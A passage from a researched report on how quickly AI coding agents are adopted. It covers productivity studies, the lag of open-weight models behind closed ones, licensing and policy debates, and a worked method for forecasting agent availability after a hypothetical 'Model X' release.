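None of these signals measures output. In a randomized trial in early 2025, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% less productive, even though the programmers thought they had become faster. Demirer and colleagues used much newer data on far more people, combining public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal Copilot data for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, and compared the two for 30 weeks. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users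 in the same year could have been using AI privately.

The table shows how much each generation of tools added by the last ten of those weeks. Supervised agents work while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a result.

| Measure of output | Code completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
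| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The study's main result, from adding up the columns, is that a developer who has adopted all three generations makes about 180% more commits, but works on only about 50% more projects and puts out only about 30% more releases (finished versions for others to use). About a fifth of the 180% comes from code completion, though people sometimes quote the whole figure as the effect of agents.

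The figures for releases are less reliable than the rest because they exclude most developers, who had published no releases in the weeks before adopting a tool. The 20% for supervised agents also covers products with very different results. Releases rose by about 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but by 1% or less for Copilot's supervised agent and for Codex, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code's users may already have been more skilled. Because a release can take months to finish, some of the gain may have come after the 30 weeks ended.

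People also tend to adopt tools at the start of a busy period, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To measure this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Commits rose by about 23% in the long run, and Docker itself may have caused part of that increase. Busy periods can therefore explain at most a modest part of the 109% increase for supervised agents.

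Why do the gains shrink so much on the way to a release? Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of steps, from lines of code to files, commits and so on. Each step combines what the previous step produced with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. They fitted the model to the results for code completion, which helps only with the first step, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the output of one step grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next step grows by a factor of:

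*G* = 1 / ∛(0.75 / *A*³ + 0.25)

Code completion raised the number of lines by 228%, so *A* is 3.28 and *G* is 1.54. The model thus predicts 54% more files, close to the 51% in the table. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 30% more commits, compared with an actual 36%. If *A* is infinite, *G* is 1.59, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next step by only 59%.

Supervised agents went far beyond that ceiling, with 187% more files. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the agents also doing some of the work in later steps, which code completion never did. Each generation of tools has taken over more of the chain, so the bottleneck isn't fixed. If an agent could review and test as well as a person, releases would rise much faster than this model predicts.

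The supply of software can grow without people using more of it. In Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new releases also rose in Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome extensions. But the total downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase in any of the three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people have no time for them.

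### Do institutions adopt slowly whatever the models can do?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from product development, the first use of products, and the much longer process of organizations changing how they work. Faster progress in models speeds up the early stages but does little for the later ones, which depend on how quickly people can learn, rewrite procedures, settle liability and satisfy regulators. Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines.

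Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that many American hospitals bought, but that turned out to miss about two-thirds of cases. They also distrust headline figures on how many people use AI. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they point out that most of these people used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

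Coding agents are a hard test for this view because they have spread quickly. Robbes and colleagues found traces of them in at least 22% of active projects 362 days after the first release of Claude Code, and adoption had been minimal before 2025. Demirer and colleagues report that by early 2026 Claude Code alone had signed more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub. Adoption extended beyond hobby projects. Among the tenth of projects with the most code, 16% had file traces, compared with 7% of the smallest.

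Large organizations were not noticeably slower to adopt agents than the rest of GitHub, at least in their public work. Robbes and colleagues found file traces of agents in 17% of the public projects of 20 large organizations, against 12% in the whole sample, but two unusual organizations raised the figure. Microsoft sells Copilot and owns about a quarter of the projects, and ioBroker, a maker of home automation software, switched all 48 of its projects to agents almost overnight. Among the other 18, the share was about 12%. Robbes and colleagues suspect that agents are more common in these organizations' private work because employers pay for them.

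Rates within this group varied widely. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, had file traces in 35% of its projects, Google in 10% and HashiCorp in 2%. All of them could buy access to much the same models, so something else must explain the differences, such as company policy or the kind of software they write. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, and Mozilla's survey also supports them. In that survey, 27% of developers named computing costs as a main challenge, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough, the one complaint that a better model would be sure to fix.

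The output results are the best evidence for their view. Programmers who make 180% more commits but only 30% more releases look a lot like factory owners who bought the motor but kept the old building. The median project that adopted agents had an agent's mark on fewer than 7% of its commits, and it hadn't reorganized around agents by early 2026.

However, their argument explains the early stages of adoption less well. Early adopters of Claude Code made many more commits within weeks of the release of Opus 4.5, before their employers had time to reorganize. The pace of model releases therefore affects how much people use agents, even if finished products lag behind. The two sides also disagree about whether the remaining bottlenecks will always depend on people. Narayanan and Kapoor treat review, testing and accountability as work that people will keep doing at a human pace. But agents have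 already taken over some of the steps between writing code and releasing it, and each one leaves less for institutions to slow down.

For now, their view fits how long it takes to get more finished software out of agents, but not how long programmers take to start using them. The speed of adoption matters more to security teams and regulators who want to know how soon many people will be running agents on a new model, because an agent can cause harm as soon as someone runs it, whether or not it has made anybody more productive.

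Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where adoption should be easiest. Programmers like new tools, tests show quickly whether code works, and most mistakes can be undone. Hospitals, banks and government offices have these advantages to a lesser degree. Hospitals, for example, will probably take years longer to adopt agents than GitHub projects did.

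## When can agents run on models anyone can download?

In 2026, the best downloadable models usually matched closed models released two to seven months earlier, depending on the test. Building an agent on a downloadable model adds little to that delay, because harnesses such as OpenCode run both open and closed models. The delay needs its own forecast because nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it onto their own machines. By contrast, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, every agent that depended on it lost its model.

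*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The company can no longer monitor use, ban a customer, or ensure that every copy runs behind a classifier. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily.

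Licenses still set some conditions on use. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture, contrasts permissive licenses, such as those for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models, with custom ones. The license for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. The license for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, requires a security review above $10 billion in revenue. Courts have tested few of these terms. They may restrain a large hosting company, but they will do little to stop someone who runs a copy in private.

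### Measuring the lag

Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a model on date *D*, and the model scores *S* on some test. The open-weight lag is:

lag = *D* − *T*

Here *T* is the first date on which a closed model scored at least *S*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The first public closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days earlier.

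For an open model, *D* has to be the day the company publishes the weights, because until then the model is available only through an API. That day can be later than the announcement. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it finished safety work.

The lag also changes after release day. Today's lag uses today's date as *D* and the best open model now available. It grows by one day every day and drops when a better open model appears. By December 3, no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its lag had grown from 64 days at release to 93. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1 and 177 days behind two days later.

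People usually want to know how long a particular closed model will stay ahead, which neither number quite measures. Raschka's dates help with that too. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 and scored below 337, so an open model had overtaken it by November 4 at the latest, 148 days after its release. Fable 5.1 kept its lead for only 64 days. Fable 5.2 scored 368, which no open model had reached by December 3, so the full length of its lead is unknown (a censored case). The release-day lag of 64 days makes the wait look short because it counts from the newest closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught. The wait for an open model to catch Fable 5 may have been more than twice as long.

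### How far behind were open models in 2026?

The broadest estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This rule is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamples of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

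According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report gives a range of two to five months, based on a composite ranking called AI World.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the AI and chip industries, has the most relevant figures for agents. They scored models on long tasks such as software engineering, web research and command-line work. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. These two cases nearly meet the definition of an open-weight equivalent, for which the record of past releases had no examples. They fall a little short because the comparison averages several tests, and because people may prefer an agent that scores lower. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi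 K3 may score higher on their tests, partly because they think Anthropic has built better products around its model.

They also argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. In the previous era, when the leading labs were competing on reasoning, open models took 8.5 months to match the era's first model. A fall from 8.5 months to 4.8 is 44%, and a fall to six months is 29%, both less than the 50% that "twice as fast" implies. There have also been only three eras, too few to establish a law.

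The lag seems somewhat longer in cybersecurity. AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was still well behind the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber tests. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened over the summer.

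Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months comes from time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a simpler calculation, applying the *D* − *T* formula to Artificial Analysis's main index, and estimated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

| Source | Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
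| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | Best on each day, January to May | 4 months on average (6 by the stricter rule) |
| 凤凰网, on Hugging Face's report | AI World ranking | Leading open models | 2 to 5 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla | METR time horizons | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
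| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent benchmarks | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | 4.8 months; 6 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 appears in the table three times, with lags from 3.4 months to almost seven. Its release date is the same each time, so the difference must come from the tests and the rules for comparison. The 3.4-month lag comes from an index of general ability. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

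Open models may lag more on long tasks, the ones people most want agents for, but this evidence is thin. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them. The six months from Cloutier and colleagues is how long GLM-5.2 took to pass one chosen model. GLM-5.2 may also have matched a newer model, which would make the lag shorter.

In an older case, OpenAI's o1-preview led open models for either about four months or more than eight, depending on the tests. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and o1-preview came out 130 days before that release. Cloutier and colleagues found that the first R1 still trailed on reasoning tests and that open models caught up only with an updated R1 in May, after 8.5 months.

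The gap varies even within one kind of work. 凤凰网 reports that on DeepSWE, a software engineering test that ran every model in the same harness, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. On a test of scientific work at the command line, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most of the open models scored below 10%. Open agents may already fix software bugs about as well as Fable 5, but it could be a long time before they are as useful to laboratory scientists.

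Most of these benchmarks are public, so developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. This probably makes the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen.

Estimates of the lag also differ in whether they count unreleased models. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview 63 days before the public got Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as Ergo, counting from partner access puts Ergo 238 days behind instead of 175. Counting from the end of training would make the lag longer still. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate 114 days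 for Mythos if it finished in mid-February. Open models also finish training before their release, so a fair comparison would move both dates. Public release dates are the right ones for forecasting when the public can run an equivalent agent, but a security team that worries about which abilities exist at all would want the earlier dates.

The lag depends as much on the choice of open model as on the choice of closed one. The table lists lags only for leading open models, and even Epoch AI's "average" is taken over days, using the best open model on each day. The typical open model is much further behind. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 beat every earlier open model when they came out. For a company that refuses to use Chinese models, Ergo's six months is a better planning estimate than Kimi's two or three.

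For agents that write software, I expect a downloadable model to match a closed one four to six months after the closed model's release. The agent benchmarks, the time horizons and the upper limit for Fable 5 all suggest roughly that range. A match can come much sooner, as the 64-day gap for Fable 5.1 shows.

### What the time horizons imply

Mozilla fitted one trend to the time horizons of closed models and another to those of open models. In its fit, the closed models' horizon doubles every 5.5 months and the open models' every 3.9 months, with open models 4.4 months behind. During a lag of 4.4 months, the closed models' horizon grows by a factor of:

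2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla's ratio between the task lengths that closed and open models can handle implies that the matching open model would manage tasks of about 6.9 hours.

The open models' doubling time gives a different ratio:

2^(4.4 / 3.9) ≈ 2.19

This would be correct if 4.4 months were the time open models still needed to reach the current level of closed models. The open horizon would then be about 5.5 hours. The two ratios differ because one is calculated backward along the closed trend and the other forward along the open trend. They would be equal if both kinds of model were improving at the same speed.

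Mozilla concludes that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours and that neither does on tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too simple, because a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. A business that needs an agent to succeed nine times out of ten would have to give either kind much shorter tasks.

If the two doubling times held, the lag would shrink. After *t* months it would be:

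lag(*t*) = 4.4 − (5.5 / 3.9 − 1) × *t* ≈ 4.4 − 0.41*t*

The lag would shrink to about two months in half a year and to zero in 10.7 months, around the end of July 2027. Open models would reach closed models' starting level in 3.1 months instead of 4.4.

This date is unreliable because it depends on the difference between two growth rates, and Mozilla describes its own calculation as a simplified reproduction. If closed models sped up now to double every 3.9 months, as open models do, the lag would fall to about 3.1 months and stay there. If open models also slowed to one doubling every 5.5 months, the lag would grow to about 6.6 months after a year. If anything, Epoch AI's averages suggest a lengthening lag, from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four months for early 2026. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight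 line to another set of scores and predicted that the lag would be zero on the day Raschka measured it at 93 days.

The lag may also shrink more slowly as it gets close to zero. Cloutier and colleagues describe how other laboratories work out what the leader has done, reproduce it, and sometimes use distillation (training a model on another model's output). All of this is much easier once the leading model exists. A laboratory that has caught up no longer has a leader to copy and would have to make the next advance itself.

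### From a download to a working agent

To run a downloaded model, a machine must be fast enough and have enough memory to hold it. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that open models released from January to July 2026 had up to 2.78 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model that size takes up about 1,390 gigabytes, while a high-end home graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, would need only about 13.5 gigabytes for its weights at the same compression and could run on that card.

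Open models that run on smaller hardware are also weaker. Mozilla found that the best open model that runs on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that runs on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. People who want to run an agent at home therefore face a longer wait than the lag for the best open models. Their choice of harness also matters, since Qwen3.8-27B's score varied by 39 points between harnesses in tests by Yao and colleagues.

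Most people can avoid the hardware problem by paying a company to host the model. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. For a developer, a hosted open model works like any other API. Hosting also makes download counts a poor measure of use. 华尔街见闻 reports that models with more than 100 billion parameters account for just 1% of Hugging Face downloads among models of known size, but a host may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

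Hosted open models are often cheap as well. AISI calculated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the attack as the other three models.

The drawback of a hosted model is that the host can monitor requests, refuse a customer or stop offering the model. The customer can still go to another host or buy a server, so the host can at most delay them. Only someone who runs their own copy on their own machine has an agent that no provider can switch off.

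Organizations find that last step hard. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* describes the survey behind Mozilla's finding that open models reach production less often. It covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026. Of those using open models, 51% had one in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. This gap of 12 percentage points was only five points at the pilot stage, so much of it arises between pilot and production.

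Large companies are well ahead of small businesses in putting closed models into production, but only slightly ahead with open ones. Among closed-model users, 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees had the models in production, compared with 54% at small businesses. For open models, the figures were 57% and 53%. If the main obstacle to running open models were a lack of money and specialists, large companies should have a bigger lead. SlashData concludes that spending more won't solve the problem by itself, and that better tools for hosting, updating and managing open models would help more than better models. Another possible explanation is that large companies have strict approval rules. Mozilla notes that closed providers include security and health-privacy compliance in their service, whereas a company that runs its own model has to arrange these itself.

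The survey asked about AI features in general, so results for agents may differ. Half of the developers also used both open and closed models, and some presumably experiment with an open model and then launch with a closed one. The finding still supports treating the first open agent and broad use of open agents as separate milestones. The first agent may appear within days of the weights' release, but a bank that wants to run it on its own servers could take months to do so.

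Once it has done so, the bank gains some stability. AISI points out that no provider can change or retire an open model that a company relies on, whereas developers who had built on GPT-4.5 had to move when OpenAI withdrew it from the API. The company can keep an agent on the same open model for years if it is willing to maintain the server and fall behind newer models.

### The American debate over open weights

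Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, US policymakers debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. In the same period, a major American laboratory resumed releasing open models.

The case for restricting open models is that nobody can reverse a release. AISI warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models with dangerous abilities, though it also lists benefits of open models and does not call for a ban. Lambert, who builds open models, argues that the United States is losing its hold on AI science because its leading models are closed, and that more openness would help safety research. He adds that many people support open models because they fear a handful of companies will control the technology.

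The two sides disagree partly about values, but it may matter more what an American ban could achieve when the leading open models are Chinese. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open models from China. American developers depend on them too. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the US from January to July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

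A ban could have stopped American hosts from offering the models, which would have removed the easiest way to use them. It could not have recalled copies people already had, or stopped Moonshot AI and Z.ai from publishing more. So it would have slowed broad use by American companies far more than it would have delayed the first open agent.

Without a ban, the next lag depends mainly on whether a few labs keep publishing their best weights. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.3 shows that they sometimes hesitate. If Moonshot AI had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on December 3 could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days instead of 93.

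## How can a forecast for the next release be built?

A forecaster can use the time agents took to become widely available after past releases to predict the wait for a model that nobody outside its developer has seen. The forecaster writes a question, picks comparable releases, estimates how long each stage takes, combines the estimates, adjusts for how the new model differs, and scores the forecast once the outcome is known. The arithmetic can be done in a spreadsheet.

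The worked example uses Model X, a hypothetical frontier model that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI announces on January 12, 2027. Some of the forecast's inputs come from past releases. Others are assumptions, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and recalculate the forecast.

### Step 1: write a question that can be settled

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from a website where people publish forecasts, recommends checking whether a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly could say for certain that the event in a question did or didn't happen. It credits this test to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. "Will agents quickly adopt the next big model?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "quickly", "adopt" and "big" mean. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" The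 driverless taxi company could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and those events could be months apart.

More precise wording can still be ambiguous. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made from cultured animal products for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

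A better question for Model X would be:

> Day 0 is the first date in January 2027 on which Anthropic, Google or OpenAI announces that people outside the company can use a general-purpose model that it calls its most capable so far. Will GitHub announce in its changelog, by 23:59 UTC on day 7, that people with a paid individual Copilot plan can select this model for agent work? A preview or gradual rollout counts from the date of the notice. A later suspension does not change a Yes. If the changelog is unavailable, the answer will be based on GitHub's documentation. If none of the three companies makes such an announcement by January 31, the question is void.

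This question specifies the model, the start, the end, the threshold, the source and the deadline. Without these details, the answer would have been disputable for past releases. GitHub (2025) offered Claude Opus 4.5 as a preview on November 24, 2025, the day of its release, but did not call it generally available until December 18. The lag is 0 days if a preview counts and 24 if it doesn't. GitHub added Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended it on June 12, so the answer is yes if the question is whether Copilot got the model within a week, but no if the question is whether Copilot had it after a week. The question specifies individual plans because, at companies with a business plan, an administrator usually has to enable a new model before employees see it.

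The source also has to make it possible to verify a No answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and settle 1,499 forecasting questions. Questions that required proof that an obscure event had not happened were among the hardest to settle. For example, nobody can prove that no programmer has built an agent on Model X. But GitHub announces new models in its changelog, so if a week passes without a notice, GitHub almost certainly hasn't added Model X.

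Even careful writers produce some bad questions. Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse and colleagues.

A forecaster needs a separate question for broad use. For Model X, broad use can be defined as at least 25% of the weekly users of one named agent product giving the model an agent task each week, for four weeks in a row. Later versions in the same line count, so an update from X to X.1 does not reset the total. AI companies publish little of this data, so the forecaster would have to arrange a survey in advance.

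### Step 2: choose the cases before looking at the outcomes

Forecasters next decide which past releases are comparable. If they look at the lags first, they can easily find reasons to leave out releases that don't fit their expectations. The safest approach is to write a rule based only on features of the release, then apply it to a list of model launches rather than a list of famous agents.

A forecast of when Copilot will support a new model could be based on the flagship models that the three laboratories have released since February 2025, when they began to launch agents together with models. It would include every such model for which both the release date and the date of Copilot support are known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 qualify, and Copilot supported each of them on the day it was released. The table shows Copilot's additions in 2026.

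| Model | Added to Copilot in 2026 | Lag from public release | Source for the Copilot date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5 | release date needed | GitHub |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 (preview) | release date needed | GitHub |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 0 days | GitHub |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | release date needed | GitHub |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | release date needed | GitHub |
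| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 0 days | GitHub |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 4 | release date needed | GitHub |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 0 days | GitHub |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 0 days | GitHub |

The newest case is the best documented. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI released both models on November 17, simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. GitHub's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) carries the same date. Raschka's figures put the public release of Fable 5.1 on September 1.

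That makes nine cases, all with a lag of zero. Five other models in the table still need a release date from their developers. Leaving them out is safe only if their lags were similar.

The rule leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 131-day wait because that model could not be added to Copilot until Copilot began offering a choice of models from different companies. Model X won't face that delay.

Recent cases should generally count for more, because Model X will be released into a market more like that of late 2026 than early 2025. A forecaster can halve a case's weight for each year of its age. GPT-6.2 Astra then counts as 0.90 of a case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet as 0.27 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if included, as 0.17. But discounting old cases also leaves less evidence, which can cancel out the benefit, as the next step shows.

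Anyone who has read this far already knows the outcomes, so they can't choose a rule completely independently of them. They can still write down a second reasonable rule and report how much the forecast changes.

### Step 3: estimate the lags

The simplest tool is the rule of succession. If an event happened in *s* of *n* comparable cases, the estimated probability that it will happen next time is:

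*P* = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It follows from assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any cases were seen. Bosse and colleagues used the same assumption to estimate what share of their questions were faulty. A human expert found that 3 in a sample of 100 should be annulled, so the estimate is (3 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 3.9%.

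Copilot added all nine models with known dates on release day, so the rule gives a forecast of 10/11, or 91%, rather than 100%. Nine cases are also compatible with true rates from about 69% to almost 100%. The estimate would rise to 15/16, or 94%, if the five models with missing dates were all added on release day, and fall to 10/16, or 63%, if none were. Looking up those five dates would take about an hour and would improve the forecast more than any refinement of the formula.

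Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 10/12, or 83%. Weighting by age raises this only to 84%, because the nine successes then count as about five.

The rule can also estimate the chance of public access by each of several deadlines. Twelve releases since February 2025 have a known delay between the day the developer first announced outside access and the day anyone could sign up or pay. Nine had no delay: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Claude 4, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon took 13 days, Claude Mythos Preview took 63 (until the release of Fable 5, its safeguarded successor), and o3 took 73. The chance of public access is therefore 10/14 (71%) on day 0, 11/14 (79%) by day 13, 12/14 (86%) by day 63 and 13/14 (93%) by day 73. The remaining 1/14 covers a model that stays restricted for more than 180 days.

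#### Censored cases

In the record of developers' own agent products, Claude 3 and GPT-4.5 are censored cases, meaning that no new product had appeared when observation ended, after 108 and 137 days respectively. Waits look too short if such cases are left out and too long if they are counted as "never".

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which comes from medical research, uses each case for as long as it lasted. The probability that the event still hasn't happened by time *t* is:

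*S*(*t*) = the product, over every event time *t*ⱼ up to *t*, of (1 − *d*ⱼ / *n*ⱼ)

Here *d*ⱼ is the number of events at that time and *n*ⱼ is the number of cases still under observation just before it. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with ten imaginary patients. After the first two deaths, survival is 9/10 × 8/9 = 80%. One patient, who was counted in both denominators, then drops out of the study. That leaves seven under observation just before the third death, when survival falls to 80% × 6/7 = 69%.

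Eight releases have a known wait for the developer's own agent product. For five of them (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6.2 Astra), the product was available by release day, so *S*(0) = 3/8 and the chance of availability by then is 62.5%. Leaving out the two censored cases would raise this chance to 5/6, or 83%.

Nothing else happens until day 255, when OpenAI launched Operator, its first agent built on GPT-4o. Claude 3 and GPT-4.5 have left the sample by then, so only GPT-4o remains, and *S* drops to zero. Taken literally, this means that every developer has an agent product within 255 days, a conclusion that depends on a single case. The standard error warns of the problem much earlier. The usual formula, Greenwood's, gives:

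√[(3/8)² × 5 / (8 × 3)] ≈ 0.17

The 62.5% is therefore uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction, and that is only one standard error.

D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and AI releases fit all three poorly. Censoring must be unrelated to the outcome, but OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, a very expensive model that was probably a poor candidate for agents anyway. Early and late releases must have the same chance of the outcome, but laboratories only began to release agents together with their models in 2025. Counting only the six releases since then raises the estimate from 62.5% to 83%. The method also needs exact dates, but even Auto-GPT's lag could be either 2 or 16 days.

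#### Skewed waits

Some waits cluster around a few months with an occasional very long one. A lognormal distribution suits this shape. It assumes that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, so the chance that the event has happened by day *t* is:

*F*(*t*) = Φ[(ln *t* − *μ*) / *σ*]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which every spreadsheet has as a function. The formula can't handle waits of zero or less, so it is useless for Copilot support. It works for the wait until an open-weight model matches a closed one, for which there are five usable cases:

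| Closed model | Days until an open model matched it | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 | 4.16 |
| o1-preview | 130 | 4.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 146 | 4.98 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 148 at most | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 183 | 5.21 |

The logarithms of the waits have a mean of 4.84 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so the median wait is e^4.84, or about 127 days. Claude Fable 5.2 is a censored case that had been out for barely a month at the last count. The fitted curve gives almost no chance of a match that early, so including it would change the fit very little.

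These five cases are weaker evidence than they look because they come from different tests, and one open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, accounts for both of the Fable cases. If o1-preview's wait was 8.5 months, as Cloutier and colleagues found, the median rises to 146 days. To allow for these uncertainties, the forecast for Model X uses a *σ* of 0.60 instead of the fitted 0.40. This gives a 28% chance of a match within 90 days of public access and a 72% chance within 180 days. With the fitted *σ*, the chances would be 20% and 81%.

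#### The spread of use

For broad use there are no past lags to fit, so the forecaster needs a model of how use grows. The Bass curve, from marketing research, supposes that people take up a product partly on their own initiative and partly because others have done so:

d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual users who have started, *p* is the rate at which people start independently, and *q* is the strength of imitation. Solving for the time needed to reach a given *F* gives:

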